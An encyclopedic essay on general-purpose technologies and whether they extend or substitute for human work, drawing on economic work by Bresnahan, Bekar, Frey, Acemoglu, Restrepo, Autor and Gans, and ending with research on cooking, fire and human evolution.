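# General-purpose technologies that extended or substituted for human capability, from fire to AI agents

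## What counts as a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology starts crude, improves for a long time, spreads through most of the economy and makes many further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Such technologies change what people can do and what others need them for. Economists and historians ask whether each one extended human capability (people did more, but still did the work) or substituted for it (the machine took over the task). Comparing the cases requires some agreement on which technologies belong in the class, and there is less agreement than the usual examples suggest.

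The concept came out of dissatisfaction with growth theory. Economists had long written an economy's output as A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is a single number standing for technology. They estimated growth in A as the output growth that capital and labour did not explain, which is sometimes called "a measure of our ignorance". In this model, the steam engine and a slightly better plough differ only in how much they add to A. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, dates the search for a richer account of technology to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when several names were in use: "general purpose engine", "enabling technologies" and, a little later, "macro-technology".

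The term "general-purpose technology" comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who argued in their 1995 article *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* that a few technologies drive whole eras of growth. In Ruttan's summary, such a technology affects many industries, keeps improving and getting cheaper, and prompts new products and processes in the industries that use it.

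The third feature matters most. Suppose a chip maker brings out a better semiconductor (the theory was modelled on that industry). Firms that build telephone exchanges or hearing aids now get more out of their own research, because the chip makes previously impossible designs feasible. Their new products enlarge the market for chips, which gives the chip maker a reason to improve the chip again. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, treat this loop between producing and using industries as what separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones. The loop also works against the usual tendency of research in a field to yield less and less.

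Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also described a weak point in this loop. The chip maker pays for all of its research but collects only part of the benefit, since some goes to the equipment firms. The equipment firms' research likewise partly benefits the chip maker. Each equipment firm also enlarges the market for chips, which benefits all the other chip users, but nobody pays it for this. Everyone therefore invests less than would be best for the whole group, and innovation comes "too little and too late", as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put it. Ruttan concluded that public money has to make up some of the shortfall.

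### The six characteristics

*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a 2018 review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, gives a longer and stricter test with six characteristics. The three economists had already written a large book on the subject, *Economic Transformations* (2005). By "technology" they mean knowledge of how to make and use things, and they use the word for the things themselves only as shorthand. The technology of electricity is the knowledge of how to generate and distribute current, and the dynamo is one piece of it.

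The first three characteristics are complementarities, which occur when one party's work on its own technology changes the value of someone else's or lets them make new inventions.

1. **With the technologies that make it up and support it.** Engineers use computers to develop new chips, and the chips go into better computers.
2. **With the inventions it enables.** These lie outside the technology itself and would have been impossible or unaffordable without it. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer the Internet.
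3. **With technologies that transform society, politics and the economy.** The three-masted sailing ship allowed the first truly global trade, shifted Europe's economic centre from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic coast and opened the way to European colonies in the Americas and Australia. The authors keep this apart from the second characteristic because plenty of ordinary technologies enable further inventions without disturbing anything so large.
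4. **No close substitutes.** For many or most of its applications, no other combination of technologies would do, and without it the whole system would stop.
5. **A wide array of applications.** The technology may have many different uses, as electricity does, or one generic use that most of the economy needs, as railways do.
6. **A crude start and a long evolution.** The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990. The authors see no fact of the matter about the year in which it became one.

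The sixth makes new technologies hard to classify, because a technology with potential may never spread. Hydrogen fuel cells, the paper's example, have many of the right properties, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread.

The fourth is the most contested. Bekar and colleagues explain it by imagining that electricity disappeared and everyone switched to the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could imperfectly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the Internet, high-speed computers or most of biotechnology. The number of technologies that would vanish is a rough measure of how general electricity has become.

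Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the criterion. They argue that almost every technology listed as general-purpose has substitutes, even if inferior ones, and that in the 1930s the gas and electricity industries competed hard for the household market. They drop the fourth characteristic from their own list but keep scope for improvement, variety of uses and the two kinds of complementarity with other technologies and inventions. They add that the technology should raise the productivity of its users' other inputs.

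The gas example is weaker than it looks, because gas could cook dinner but could not run a radio. Bekar and colleagues provide a better example in their review when they fault an earlier growth model for leaving out competition between general-purpose technologies, "as electricity did with steam and steam with water wheels". A mill owner who could choose between steam and water had a substitute. The criterion seems to hold for a mature technology, once other inventions depend on it, but to fail when the same technology is young and mostly does old jobs in a new way, so it is a poor guide to recent technologies.

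### Why productivity is not on the list

Some definitions of a general-purpose technology mention economic growth. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, comparing electricity with information technology in 2005, required a technology to be "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues reject this requirement. They argue that if the definition includes a large effect on the economy, researchers cannot study when such technologies have large effects and when they do not, because technologies without large effects would already be excluded.

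The laser is a test case for the six characteristics. It qualifies as a general-purpose technology because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it, and it has led to developments that would have been impossible without it. Yet it caused no upheaval in the economy as a whole. The proposed explanation is that lasers fitted into existing firms and institutions, whereas most general-purpose technologies require people to change a good deal around them first.

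Timing is another reason for caution. Agrawal and colleagues describe research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in which measured productivity fell for some years at firms that invested in information technology before it rose, apparently because the firms were spending on intangible assets that the statistics miss. Carlaw and Lipsey simulated economy-wide growth with several general-purpose technologies in use at once and found no consistent link between the arrival of a new one and either a slowdown or a surge, because the effects of technologies at different stages usually cancelled out.

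Statistical tests have produced some odd results. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) used patent citations to measure how general electricity was, and found that later patents in other fields cited electrical patents less widely than some others, such as chemical patents. They concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventor of a television or a washing machine does not cite electricity, even though the invention depends on it. The more a technology is taken for granted, the fewer citations it attracts. Many elements of the redesign of factories around electric motors were never patented.

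That reply is convincing about patents, but membership of the class still depends on historical judgement. Bekar and colleagues hold that a historian can show that a technology belongs by documenting all six characteristics, but that failing to find them rarely proves it doesn't, because further research might turn them up. They say a technology can be ruled out conclusively only when its uses are few enough to enumerate. Because ruling a technology out is so hard, lists based on this definition will tend to be long.

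### Whose list

Lists of general-purpose technologies vary widely in length. Some scholars include only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with less confidence, information and communication technology. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar counted 24 over all of history in their 2005 book. Their list starts with the domestication of plants and animals and the smelting of ore, and ends with biotechnology and nanotechnology. It includes writing, bronze, the water wheel, printing, the steam engine, the factory system, electricity, the computer and the Internet, but not nuclear power. They treat the mastery of fire, spoken language, clothing, pottery and edged tools separately, as older foundations on which the 24 depend.

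Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, lists nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies, alongside aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and the space industries. He was studying how much American industry owed to military research and purchasing, and his selection reflects that purpose. An earlier paper by Ruttan lists five, with "nuclear energy and electric power" as a single entry, so nuclear power qualifies there by being grouped with electric power. Whether nuclear power qualifies on its own is disputed, chiefly because it supplies the same electricity as other power stations.

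Printing's regular place on such lists is open to dispute. The economic historian Mokyr (2006), reviewing the 2005 book, objected that electric power and microprocessors go into making many other goods, while a printing press or a ship yields one kind of output with many uses. If ships qualify because they can carry almost anything, he asked, why not the screw, which goes into almost every mechanical device, or the pulley or the lever? He also doubted whether "factory production" was a technique at all.

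The 2018 review addresses the first point with two definitions that differ in one phrase. Under the narrower definition, a general-purpose technology "has many uses" across most of the economy; under the wider one, it "is widely used" there. Printing, railways, motor vehicles and aeroplanes qualify only under the wider definition. Bekar and colleagues prefer that one because they want to study how such technologies compete, combine and replace one another, and a list of two or three would leave little to study. They exclude the screw because it has close substitutes. They do not say the same of the lever, which they mention only to distinguish a technology (how to make a lever) from the principle behind it (mechanical advantage).

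Artificial intelligence came too late to be included in these lists. Agrawal and colleagues assume for their analysis that it qualifies. They cite the rapid growth of AI patenting since 2010 and innovation in the industries that use AI as signs that the feedback loop may be starting. They leave open whether AI is a general-purpose technology in its own right or part of a broader one.

### The cotton gin and the felt-tipped pen

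The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. In 2011 he used two examples to argue that being general is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to be important. The cotton gin did only one job, separating cotton fibre from seed, but it arguably had large effects on productivity and much else. The felt-tipped pen has very general uses, yet it was only a marginal improvement on earlier pens.

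Bekar and colleagues accept the first half of the objection. They say their theory allows a single-purpose invention to have some of the same effects. They answer the second half by arguing that the pen fails the fourth characteristic because it has many close substitutes. This reply is slightly unsatisfying because it depends on the least secure of the six characteristics. But the pen would fail on other grounds too, including on the list that Cave and colleagues prefer, because it did not lead to a cascade of new inventions.

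Field's broader complaint is harder to answer. He questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough history in common to justify a shared category, and he accuses those who use the category of getting that history wrong. For instance, he says they treat the dynamo as the critical invention in commercial electric power when, in his view, it was the steam turbine. Bekar and colleagues partly concede the point about the dynamo. They admit that their 2005 book appears to put too much weight on that machine and its date, 1867, and now insist that no single artefact is the technology. They count the turbine as a complement to electricity, not a part of it. They defend the category itself by comparing it to how economists classify markets. Firms vary continuously in how many rivals they face, yet economists still find it useful to speak of monopoly and oligopoly. Technologies likewise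 range from very specific to very general, and the category covers the general end, with borderline cases to be expected.

This defends the concept only as a tool for modelling growth and leaves open whether it is useful to historians. All six characteristics describe how a technology develops and how it affects other technologies and the structures of the economy and society. Calling electricity or the computer general-purpose therefore describes how far it spread and how much else came to depend on it. None of the characteristics refers to the person doing the work, so a technology can meet all six whether it extends what people do or substitutes for them.

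## How economists tell extending from substituting

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey calls a technology "replacing" if it makes jobs and skills redundant, and "enabling" if it makes people more productive in their existing tasks or creates new jobs for them. He uses the distinction to explain why some waves of invention hurt workers and others helped them. Liam Kennedy, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, cites Frey's figures for Britain between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker grew by 46% but real weekly wages by only 12%. Frey blames that gap on machines that replaced workers. He credits enabling technologies, such as the electrified factory, with the rising pay of the first three-quarters of the twentieth century, and he thinks computers have brought back the pattern of 1780 to 1840.

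A reviewer in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the distinction makes little sense, because any tool that enables one worker to produce more replaces another worker. If two people each make five widgets a day and a new tool lets one of them make ten, the other is no longer needed. A machine that replaces both of them also enables the person who operates it.

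Frey's examples support the reviewer's point. He classes the plough as enabling, then quotes a historian who describes it as substituting animal power for human energy. The gig mill, a textile machine from the period Frey classes as replacing, let one man and two boys do the work of eighteen men and six boys. Ford's assembly line, from the period he classes as enabling, cut the assembly of a Model T from about twelve man-hours in 1913 to one and a half a year later. If a boy counts the same as a man, the gig mill and the assembly line both cut the labour needed by about seven-eighths.

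The reviewer also accused Frey of circular reasoning. Frey takes falling real wages as evidence that technology has become more replacing, and rising wages as evidence that it was enabling, so he cannot then use the type of technology to explain wages. The reviewer preferred to explain them by how easily employers could staff the new machines with cheaper people, such as the children in early cotton mills. Kennedy liked the book much more, but he too thought it did not fully explain why replacing technologies had become more common, and that it neglected anti-union laws and tax cuts since the 1980s.

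### Who does which task

The widget example assumes that customers want only ten widgets a day. If the tool makes widgets cheaper and customers buy twenty, both workers keep their jobs. But the reviewer is right that a count of workers per widget, or per car, cannot show whether a tool enables workers or replaces them.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and ask whether a technology moves tasks from one to the other. A tool that lets a person make ten widgets extends what that person can do, because the person still does the task, while a machine that makes the ten widgets itself substitutes for the person. The saving in labour was the same for the gig mill and Ford's assembly line, but only the gig mill took over the main task. It raised the nap on cloth, which men had done by hand, whereas men on Ford's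 line still fitted the parts to cars that the line brought to them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo describe two opposing consequences of substitution. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks, which comes from the savings that the machines make possible. Either can be larger. A simple version of their model shows when:

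Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and I is the share of tasks that machines do. Machines and workers are each spread evenly over their tasks, so each machine task gets K/I machines and each human task gets L/(1 − I) workers. Output is the weighted geometric average of K/I and L/(1 − I), and the weights are the task shares, I and 1 − I. This formula implies that buyers spend equally on every task. Workers do a share 1 − I of the tasks, so labour's share of income is also 1 − I, and each worker's wage is (1 − I)Y/L.

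Now suppose there are 100 workers, and engineers find a way for machines to do another tenth of all tasks, so that I rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Machines (K) | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 196 → 200 (+2%) | 1.18 → 1.00 (−15%) | 60% → 50% |
| 1,000 | 492 → 632 (+28%) | 2.95 → 3.16 (+7%) | 60% → 50% |

In both rows, the same tasks move to machines and labour's share of output falls by a sixth, so output has to grow by a fifth just to keep the wage where it was. Output rises by only 2% in one row, so the wage falls, but it rises by 28% in the other, which is enough to raise the wage. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) breaks down the wage response to AI in the same way, as the rise in output per worker minus the fall in labour's share.

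Output grows by different amounts in the two cases because the machines cost different amounts. Machines receive the income that workers do not, so each machine rents for IY/K. With 100 machines, each costs 0.78 at the start, against 1.18 for a worker, and both cost 1.00 by the time machines do half the tasks. Handing over the last few tasks before that point saves almost nothing. With 1,000 machines, each costs about 0.20 at the start, against 2.95 for a worker. Every task that moves to machines then saves a lot, and the extra output raises the value of the tasks that people still do. Substitution is therefore most likely to lower wages when machines cost only slightly less than the workers they replace.

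The example also holds the number of machines fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that automation tends to attract more investment, and that the extra capital raises demand for labour. In the formula, if machines already do half the tasks, going from 100 machines to 1,000 raises the wage from 1.00 to 3.16. Improving the machines that already do a task has a similar effect, since it doesn't replace people in any more tasks.

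The formula can also represent the widget-maker's tool. Suppose a tool doubles what each worker achieves in the tasks people already do, with 100 machines and I still at 0.4. Output rises from 196 to 297, the wage rises from 1.18 to 1.78, and labour's share stays at 60%. This answers the City Journal reviewer for the economy as a whole, because the two kinds of technology affect labour's share differently even if they save the same number of hours. It is less reassuring for the second widget-maker, because the formula keeps all 100 workers employed. It assumes that anyone who loses a job finds another, and leaves out the months or years in between.

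In practice, displacement can outweigh the effects that offset it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

### How new tasks restore labour's share

If machines only took tasks over, labour's share of income would drift towards zero. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that labour's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation. It has since fallen, from 74% of value added in 1981 to 46% in 2016 in US manufacturing, and from 58% to 52% in national income. Rich countries also tend to have higher labour shares than poor ones, although they use more machines. In 2020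 the share was 60.5% in Northern America and 51.8% in sub-Saharan Africa.

Higher productivity cannot explain this by itself. In the worked example, it raised the wage when machines were plentiful, but labour's share still fell. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation also helps by creating work in other industries, such as designing and repairing the machines, but they cite evidence that this contribution was fairly small in the United States after the Second World War. They give most of the credit to new tasks, work that did not exist before and that people, at least at first, do better than machines.

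In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally valuable tasks, machines do 50 and people do 50. If 25 new tasks appear and people do all of them, people then do 75 of the 125 tasks. Labour's share rises to 60%, its level before the last round of automation, though machines still do 50 tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect, and in its model the effect always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour.

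Labour's share therefore depends heavily on how fast new tasks arrive. In the simulated economy of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), that share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if there are no new tasks, or about 60% if new tasks balance automation. How strongly new tasks offset automation is an assumption of the simulation, so it does not predict which outcome will happen. New tasks also may not go to the people who lost the old ones.

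### Five kinds of technology

Frey's "enabling" category covers both tools that make people better at their existing tasks and technologies that give them new ones. Acemoglu and colleagues separate the two and divide the rest further, for five categories in total. They want to identify "pro-worker" technologies, which they define as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. By expertise they mean the know-how for a particular task, such as welding or translating, as distinct from broad skills like creativity. Most of their examples concern an electrician.

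| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper instead of a hand stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
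| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |

A better cable stripper may help or hurt electricians, because it can lower the price of their work. Suppose it lets an electrician wire twelve rooms a week instead of ten, and competition then pushes the price of a room from $100 to $80. The electrician's weekly revenue falls from $1,000 to $960. Customers have gained, and workers as a whole may have gained too, but this electrician has not. The City Journal reviewer's point about widgets therefore also applies within a single trade.

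Besides taking over a task, automation can make the expertise behind it worthless. If installing cable took years of training, a robot that does it wastes that training, whatever the electrician does next, but little is lost if anyone could learn the job in an afternoon. Acemoglu and colleagues use this difference to explain why Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Word processors saved them typing, which studios had never paid them for, whereas AI threatened their expertise in crafting stories.

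The pulse oximeter is an example of levelling. Before it, measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood took one person to draw the blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can take a reading in moments. Because new people can do an old task, the technician's work becomes more valuable, while those who did the job before become less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases.

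Technologies that create new tasks avoid these conflicts, at least in principle. Ethernet, fibre optics and heating systems that respond to people in a room all need cabling that somebody has to plan, install and maintain, so electricians had to learn skills that none had needed before. Demand for their work rose, their expertise gained value, and no existing specialists lost a market. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only this category "unambiguously pro-worker".

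The scheme is more precise than Frey's, but where one task ends and another begins is partly a matter of choice. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks can be defined broadly or narrowly. They count the electric cable stripper as augmenting because the electrician still strips the cable, yet they count the word processor as automation even though the screenwriter still writes the script. If the electrician's task were defined more narrowly (as squeezing the handles, say), the stripper would count as automation too. Counting tasks is still better than counting workers, but two careful people could classify the same tool differently.

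The favourable verdict on new tasks also has a weakness. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and some were arguably new occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues treat these jobs as closer to "more work" than "new work", because the expertise they required was abundant or easy to acquire, and pay was therefore low. The distinction is reasonable, but if work counts as fully new only when it requires scarce expertise, the claim that new work raises the value of expertise is partly true by definition.

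Most technologies also mix several categories. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps aircraft mechanics diagnose faults. Experienced mechanics could use it to tackle rare problems they couldn't handle before, which creates new tasks. Novices could use it to do work that only experienced mechanics did before, which is levelling. Whether experienced mechanics end up better off depends on which use dominates.

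### Does wider access make expertise worth less?

Acemoglu and colleagues say that expertise earns a good wage only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people from colliding, but the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guards' job within three days, while controllers need years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

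Joshua Gans, an economist who wrote a long reply to the paper, thinks this condition undermines the whole definition. A pro-worker technology has to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But when more people can do something, it becomes less scarce and its price falls. Gans compares levelling technologies with education. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and they lost that advantage once schools taught everyone, yet nobody concludes that universal schooling is bad for workers. He thinks a normal person would call both levelling and labour-augmenting technologies pro-worker.

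The paper's figures on taxi drivers allow a rough test. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber removed the need to know a city's streets or hold a taxi licence. The United States had 288,971 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,371 in 2018, a rise of 170% (the main text gives around 60%, which does not match these counts). Their average income fell from 67% of the economy-wide average to 55%, so the price of the expertise fell, as Gans would expect. But multiplying the number of drivers by their relative pay gives a combined income equal to that of about 194,000 average earners in 2000 and 429,000 in 2018, so drivers as a group earned more than twice as much relative to the average.

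This calculation makes ride-hailing look somewhat better than it was, because many of the new drivers would have earned something elsewhere, and the averages do not show what happened to those who were already driving in 2000. It still shows that there is no single answer to whether a technology is "good for workers" when newcomers gain and incumbents lose. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, though they accept that newcomers vastly outnumber incumbents. The same weighting would count against universal literacy because medieval scribes lost by it, so Gans has a strong case against how they apply the label to levelling. His case against their analysis is weaker, since they call levelling ambiguous rather than harmful and say that technologies outside their definition can still be desirable.

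His objection is weaker against new tasks, because a price can rise when demand grows as well as when supply shrinks. Large datasets created a demand for data scientists that had hardly existed before. In 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. People could do more than before and their expertise was worth more. Both can happen as long as demand exceeds the number of people who have learned the skill.

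Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a second AI tool, which retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. They count it as pro-worker because there are almost no spacecraft mechanics for the newcomers to compete with. Once there are, an improved version would bring in rivals and become a levelling technology. They acknowledge this but say it worries them less, since most people dislike competition in practice. Still, it means the tool is "unambiguously" pro-worker only in the early years of a new task, before many people have learned to do it.

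Gans also asked what market failure would justify promoting one kind of technology over another. With fossil fuels, the answer was unpriced pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues offer several answers for AI, and the most specific concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. An employer can gain by automating these workers' jobs even if total output falls, because the saving on wages goes to shareholders. This is a real market failure, but it is hard to tell how common it is. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into automation, and in the abstract of the working-paper version they claim only that market failures "may lead to" too little investment in pro-worker AI.

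### Measuring the two with job titles and patents

Economists can use the task model to decide what to look for, but they still have to observe the tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from industry data, including movements in labour's share. This is close to the reasoning that the City Journal reviewer objected to in Frey, because it uses the outcome to identify the cause. A better test would classify technologies without using data on wages or employment.

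Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, built such a test for the United States from 1940 to 2018. They first identified new kinds of work using the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles, which staff use to classify what people write on their forms. When staff repeatedly see a title that doesn't fit the index, managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Comparing successive editions shows which kinds of work appeared in each decade, though a new title often marks a job that had existed for some time before it became common enough to list.

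Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of Americans working in 2018 had jobs under titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau does not count the people under each title. They assumed that if half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers held them. They checked this method against the full 1940 census, where individual answers are available, and found that occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, though the increase was less than proportional.

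The 1940 records also bear on Gans's objection. People in new kinds of work earned 6% more than similar people in older work within the same occupation. New expertise may therefore raise pay, as Acemoglu and colleagues suppose, although Autor and colleagues could not rule out that new work attracted people who were more able.

For the technologies themselves, they used the text of all US utility patents issued from 1920 to 2018. They compared each patent with two descriptions of every occupation:

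- **What its workers do.** An official dictionary of occupations lists the tasks of each job. A patent whose wording is close to those tasks probably describes a machine or method that could perform them, so it counts as automation. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the work of mail handlers.
- **What its workers produce.** The census job titles stand in for this. A patent close to these titles probably improves or extends what the occupation offers, so it counts as augmentation. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matched the title of fingernail technician.

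The comparison depends more on meaning than on exact wording. Software turns each text into numbers that place related words, such as "research" and "quantify", close together. Autor and colleagues kept the closest 15% of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. One patent can extend one occupation and substitute for another. For example, a method of storing confidential information counted as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for billing clerks.

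Between 1980 and 2018, occupations with many augmentation patents usually had many automation patents too, with a correlation of 0.74 out of a maximum of 1. The City Journal reviewer was therefore right that enabling and replacing tend to arrive together. But new job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation patents, while automation patents did not speed up their arrival. Technology does not account for all new work, because shifts in demand also mattered. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it hit, and an ageing population sped it up in others.

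Augmentation and automation patents also had opposite effects on employment. Simply comparing patent exposure with employment growth could mislead, because inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and used only the predicted part of patenting to estimate the effects. With this method, they found that 10% more exposure to augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more exposure to automation patents reduced it by 0.42%.

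The balance between the two worsened after 1980:

| Effect of 10% more exposure on employment over a decade | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation patents | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation patents | −0.28% (could be zero) | −0.51% |

Autor and colleagues conclude that the drag from automation has grown over the past four decades while the boost from augmentation has not. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, but their simpler regressions, which leave out the old breakthroughs, show the same change more sharply. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar view with a different method, attributing the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

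New work also shifted to different occupations after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980 it had appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including factory and office jobs with middling pay. After 1980 it was mainly in the professions for college graduates and in low-paid personal and health services for people without degrees. A machinist who lost a job to automation in the 1990s was unlikely to have the qualifications for most of the better-paid new work.

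Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to settle how much the balance has changed, since 10% more patents may not mean the same amount of technology in 1950 as in 2000. Their method also compares occupations within an industry, so it detects displacement well but misses most of the productivity effect, which spreads across the economy as goods become cheaper. In these figures, demand for typists can fall relative to every other occupation while total demand for labour rises, as it does in the worked example with 1,000 machines.

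## Fire

Fire is one of the older technologies underlying those on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list. Cooking does some of the work of chewing and digestion, which is an unusual kind of work for a technology to take over. Looms and computers, by contrast, do tasks that people once did with their hands or heads.

### How cooking replaces chewing and digestion

A raw tuber stores its starch in tightly packed granules. When heated with water, the granules swell and lose their ordered structure, a change called gelatinisation. Amylase, the enzyme that digests starch, works poorly on granules that haven't gelatinised. Heat also unfolds the proteins in meat, which lets digestive enzymes reach them, and at about 65–70°C it turns collagen, the tough material that binds muscle together, into soft gelatin. Cooked food therefore generally needs less chewing, provides more energy and takes less energy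 to digest.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham built a theory of human evolution on these facts, first in a 1999 article and then in his book *Catching Fire* (2009). *Homo erectus*, an early human species that appeared in Africa nearly two million years ago, had a larger brain than its ancestors but smaller teeth and, judging from its skeleton, a smaller gut. A large brain uses a great deal of energy, and small teeth and a short gut are poorly suited to a diet of raw roots and meat. Wrangham proposes that *Homo erectus* cooked its food. Softer food would have made big teeth and a long gut unnecessary, and the energy saved on digestion could have supported a larger brain. He also notes that people today cannot get enough energy from raw wild food, even if it includes meat.

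If he is right, people could not reverse this substitution, because once their bodies had adapted to cooked food, they needed fire to live. But the eater benefited from the saving, so nobody was displaced as weavers were by looms. Cooking also brought new tasks, since somebody had to find dry wood, carry it home and keep the fire alight.

In *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, Carmody, Dannemann, Wrangham and colleagues (2016) looked for traces of this adaptation in human genes. They divided 24 mice equally among six diets for five days. The mice ate lean beef or sweet potato, served raw, cooked, or cooked in a half-sized ration to separate the effect of cooking from the effect of eating more. The researchers roasted the beef for 12 minutes at 200°C and the sweet potato for 25 minutes at 204°C, long enough to gelatinise all its starch. They then measured which genes were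 active in the mice's livers.

In mice, eating cooked food changed the activity of some genes, while calorie intake and weight gain or loss had no detectable effect. Many of the genes that responded to cooking also differ in activity between the livers of humans and other primates. More of these overlapping genes than expected by chance show signs of natural selection in the human line. The selected changes occurred before modern humans split from the Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups, so Carmody and colleagues concluded that adaptation to cooked food began at least 275,000 years ago.

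This is decent evidence that people have cooked for long enough to change their genes, although four mice per diet is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence for Wrangham's date, because 275,000 years is only a minimum and *Homo erectus* is more than six times as old.

### Other explanations for smaller teeth and early fires

In another feeding experiment, *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) found no benefit from cooking meat. Mice given similar amounts of raw or cooked meat for four days had similar changes in weight. The benefit of cooking starchy plants is better established.

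The archaeologists Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, doubt that cooking yielded enough extra energy to justify keeping a fire. They estimate that hunting large animals yielded about 16,300 kilocalories an hour and gathering plants about 1,400. Cooking makes protein about 13% more digestible but fat only about 4%, so it adds about 8% to the energy from a large animal, or 1,200 kilocalories per hour of hunting. For plants, it adds only a few hundred kilocalories per hour of gathering. Keeping a fire going uses an estimated high hundreds of kilocalories an hour. They suggest that people first used fire to preserve meat by smoking it and to drive predators away from it. A hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if the meat didn't spoil and predators didn't take it.

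The hunting figure comes from only eight records of recent hunters, who had bows that *Homo erectus* lacked. 1,200 is also more than the high hundreds, so cooking meat might have been worthwhile on these numbers, although an hour of hunting and an hour of keeping a fire are hard to compare. More importantly, a group that already kept a fire burning to guard its meat could have cooked on it with almost no extra effort. The argument is stronger as an explanation of why people first wanted fire than as evidence that they did not cook.

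Stone tools are a more serious rival to cooking as the explanation for small teeth. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman had volunteers chew goat meat and root vegetables prepared in different ways. In 2016 they calculated that early humans would have chewed 17% less often and 26% less forcefully by getting a third of their diet from meat, slicing it and pounding their roots. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* reports their conclusion that meat and stone tools together first made smaller teeth and jaws possible. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) adds that people with smaller teeth may then have come to depend on preparing food with stone tools, much as Wrangham argues they came to depend on fire. The finding does not settle what explains changes in guts and brains, because pounding a root makes it easier to chew but does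 not gelatinise its starch.

Wrangham's theory also requires that people had fire about 1.8 million years ago. In 2016 the oldest widely accepted evidence of fire use was about a million years old, from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, and signs of fire were only occasional until much later. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap with burned bones of small animals from a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, probably near the older end of that range. Two independent methods indicated that all 32 white and grey bones tested had burned. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave at the time, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so somebody must have carried fire in.

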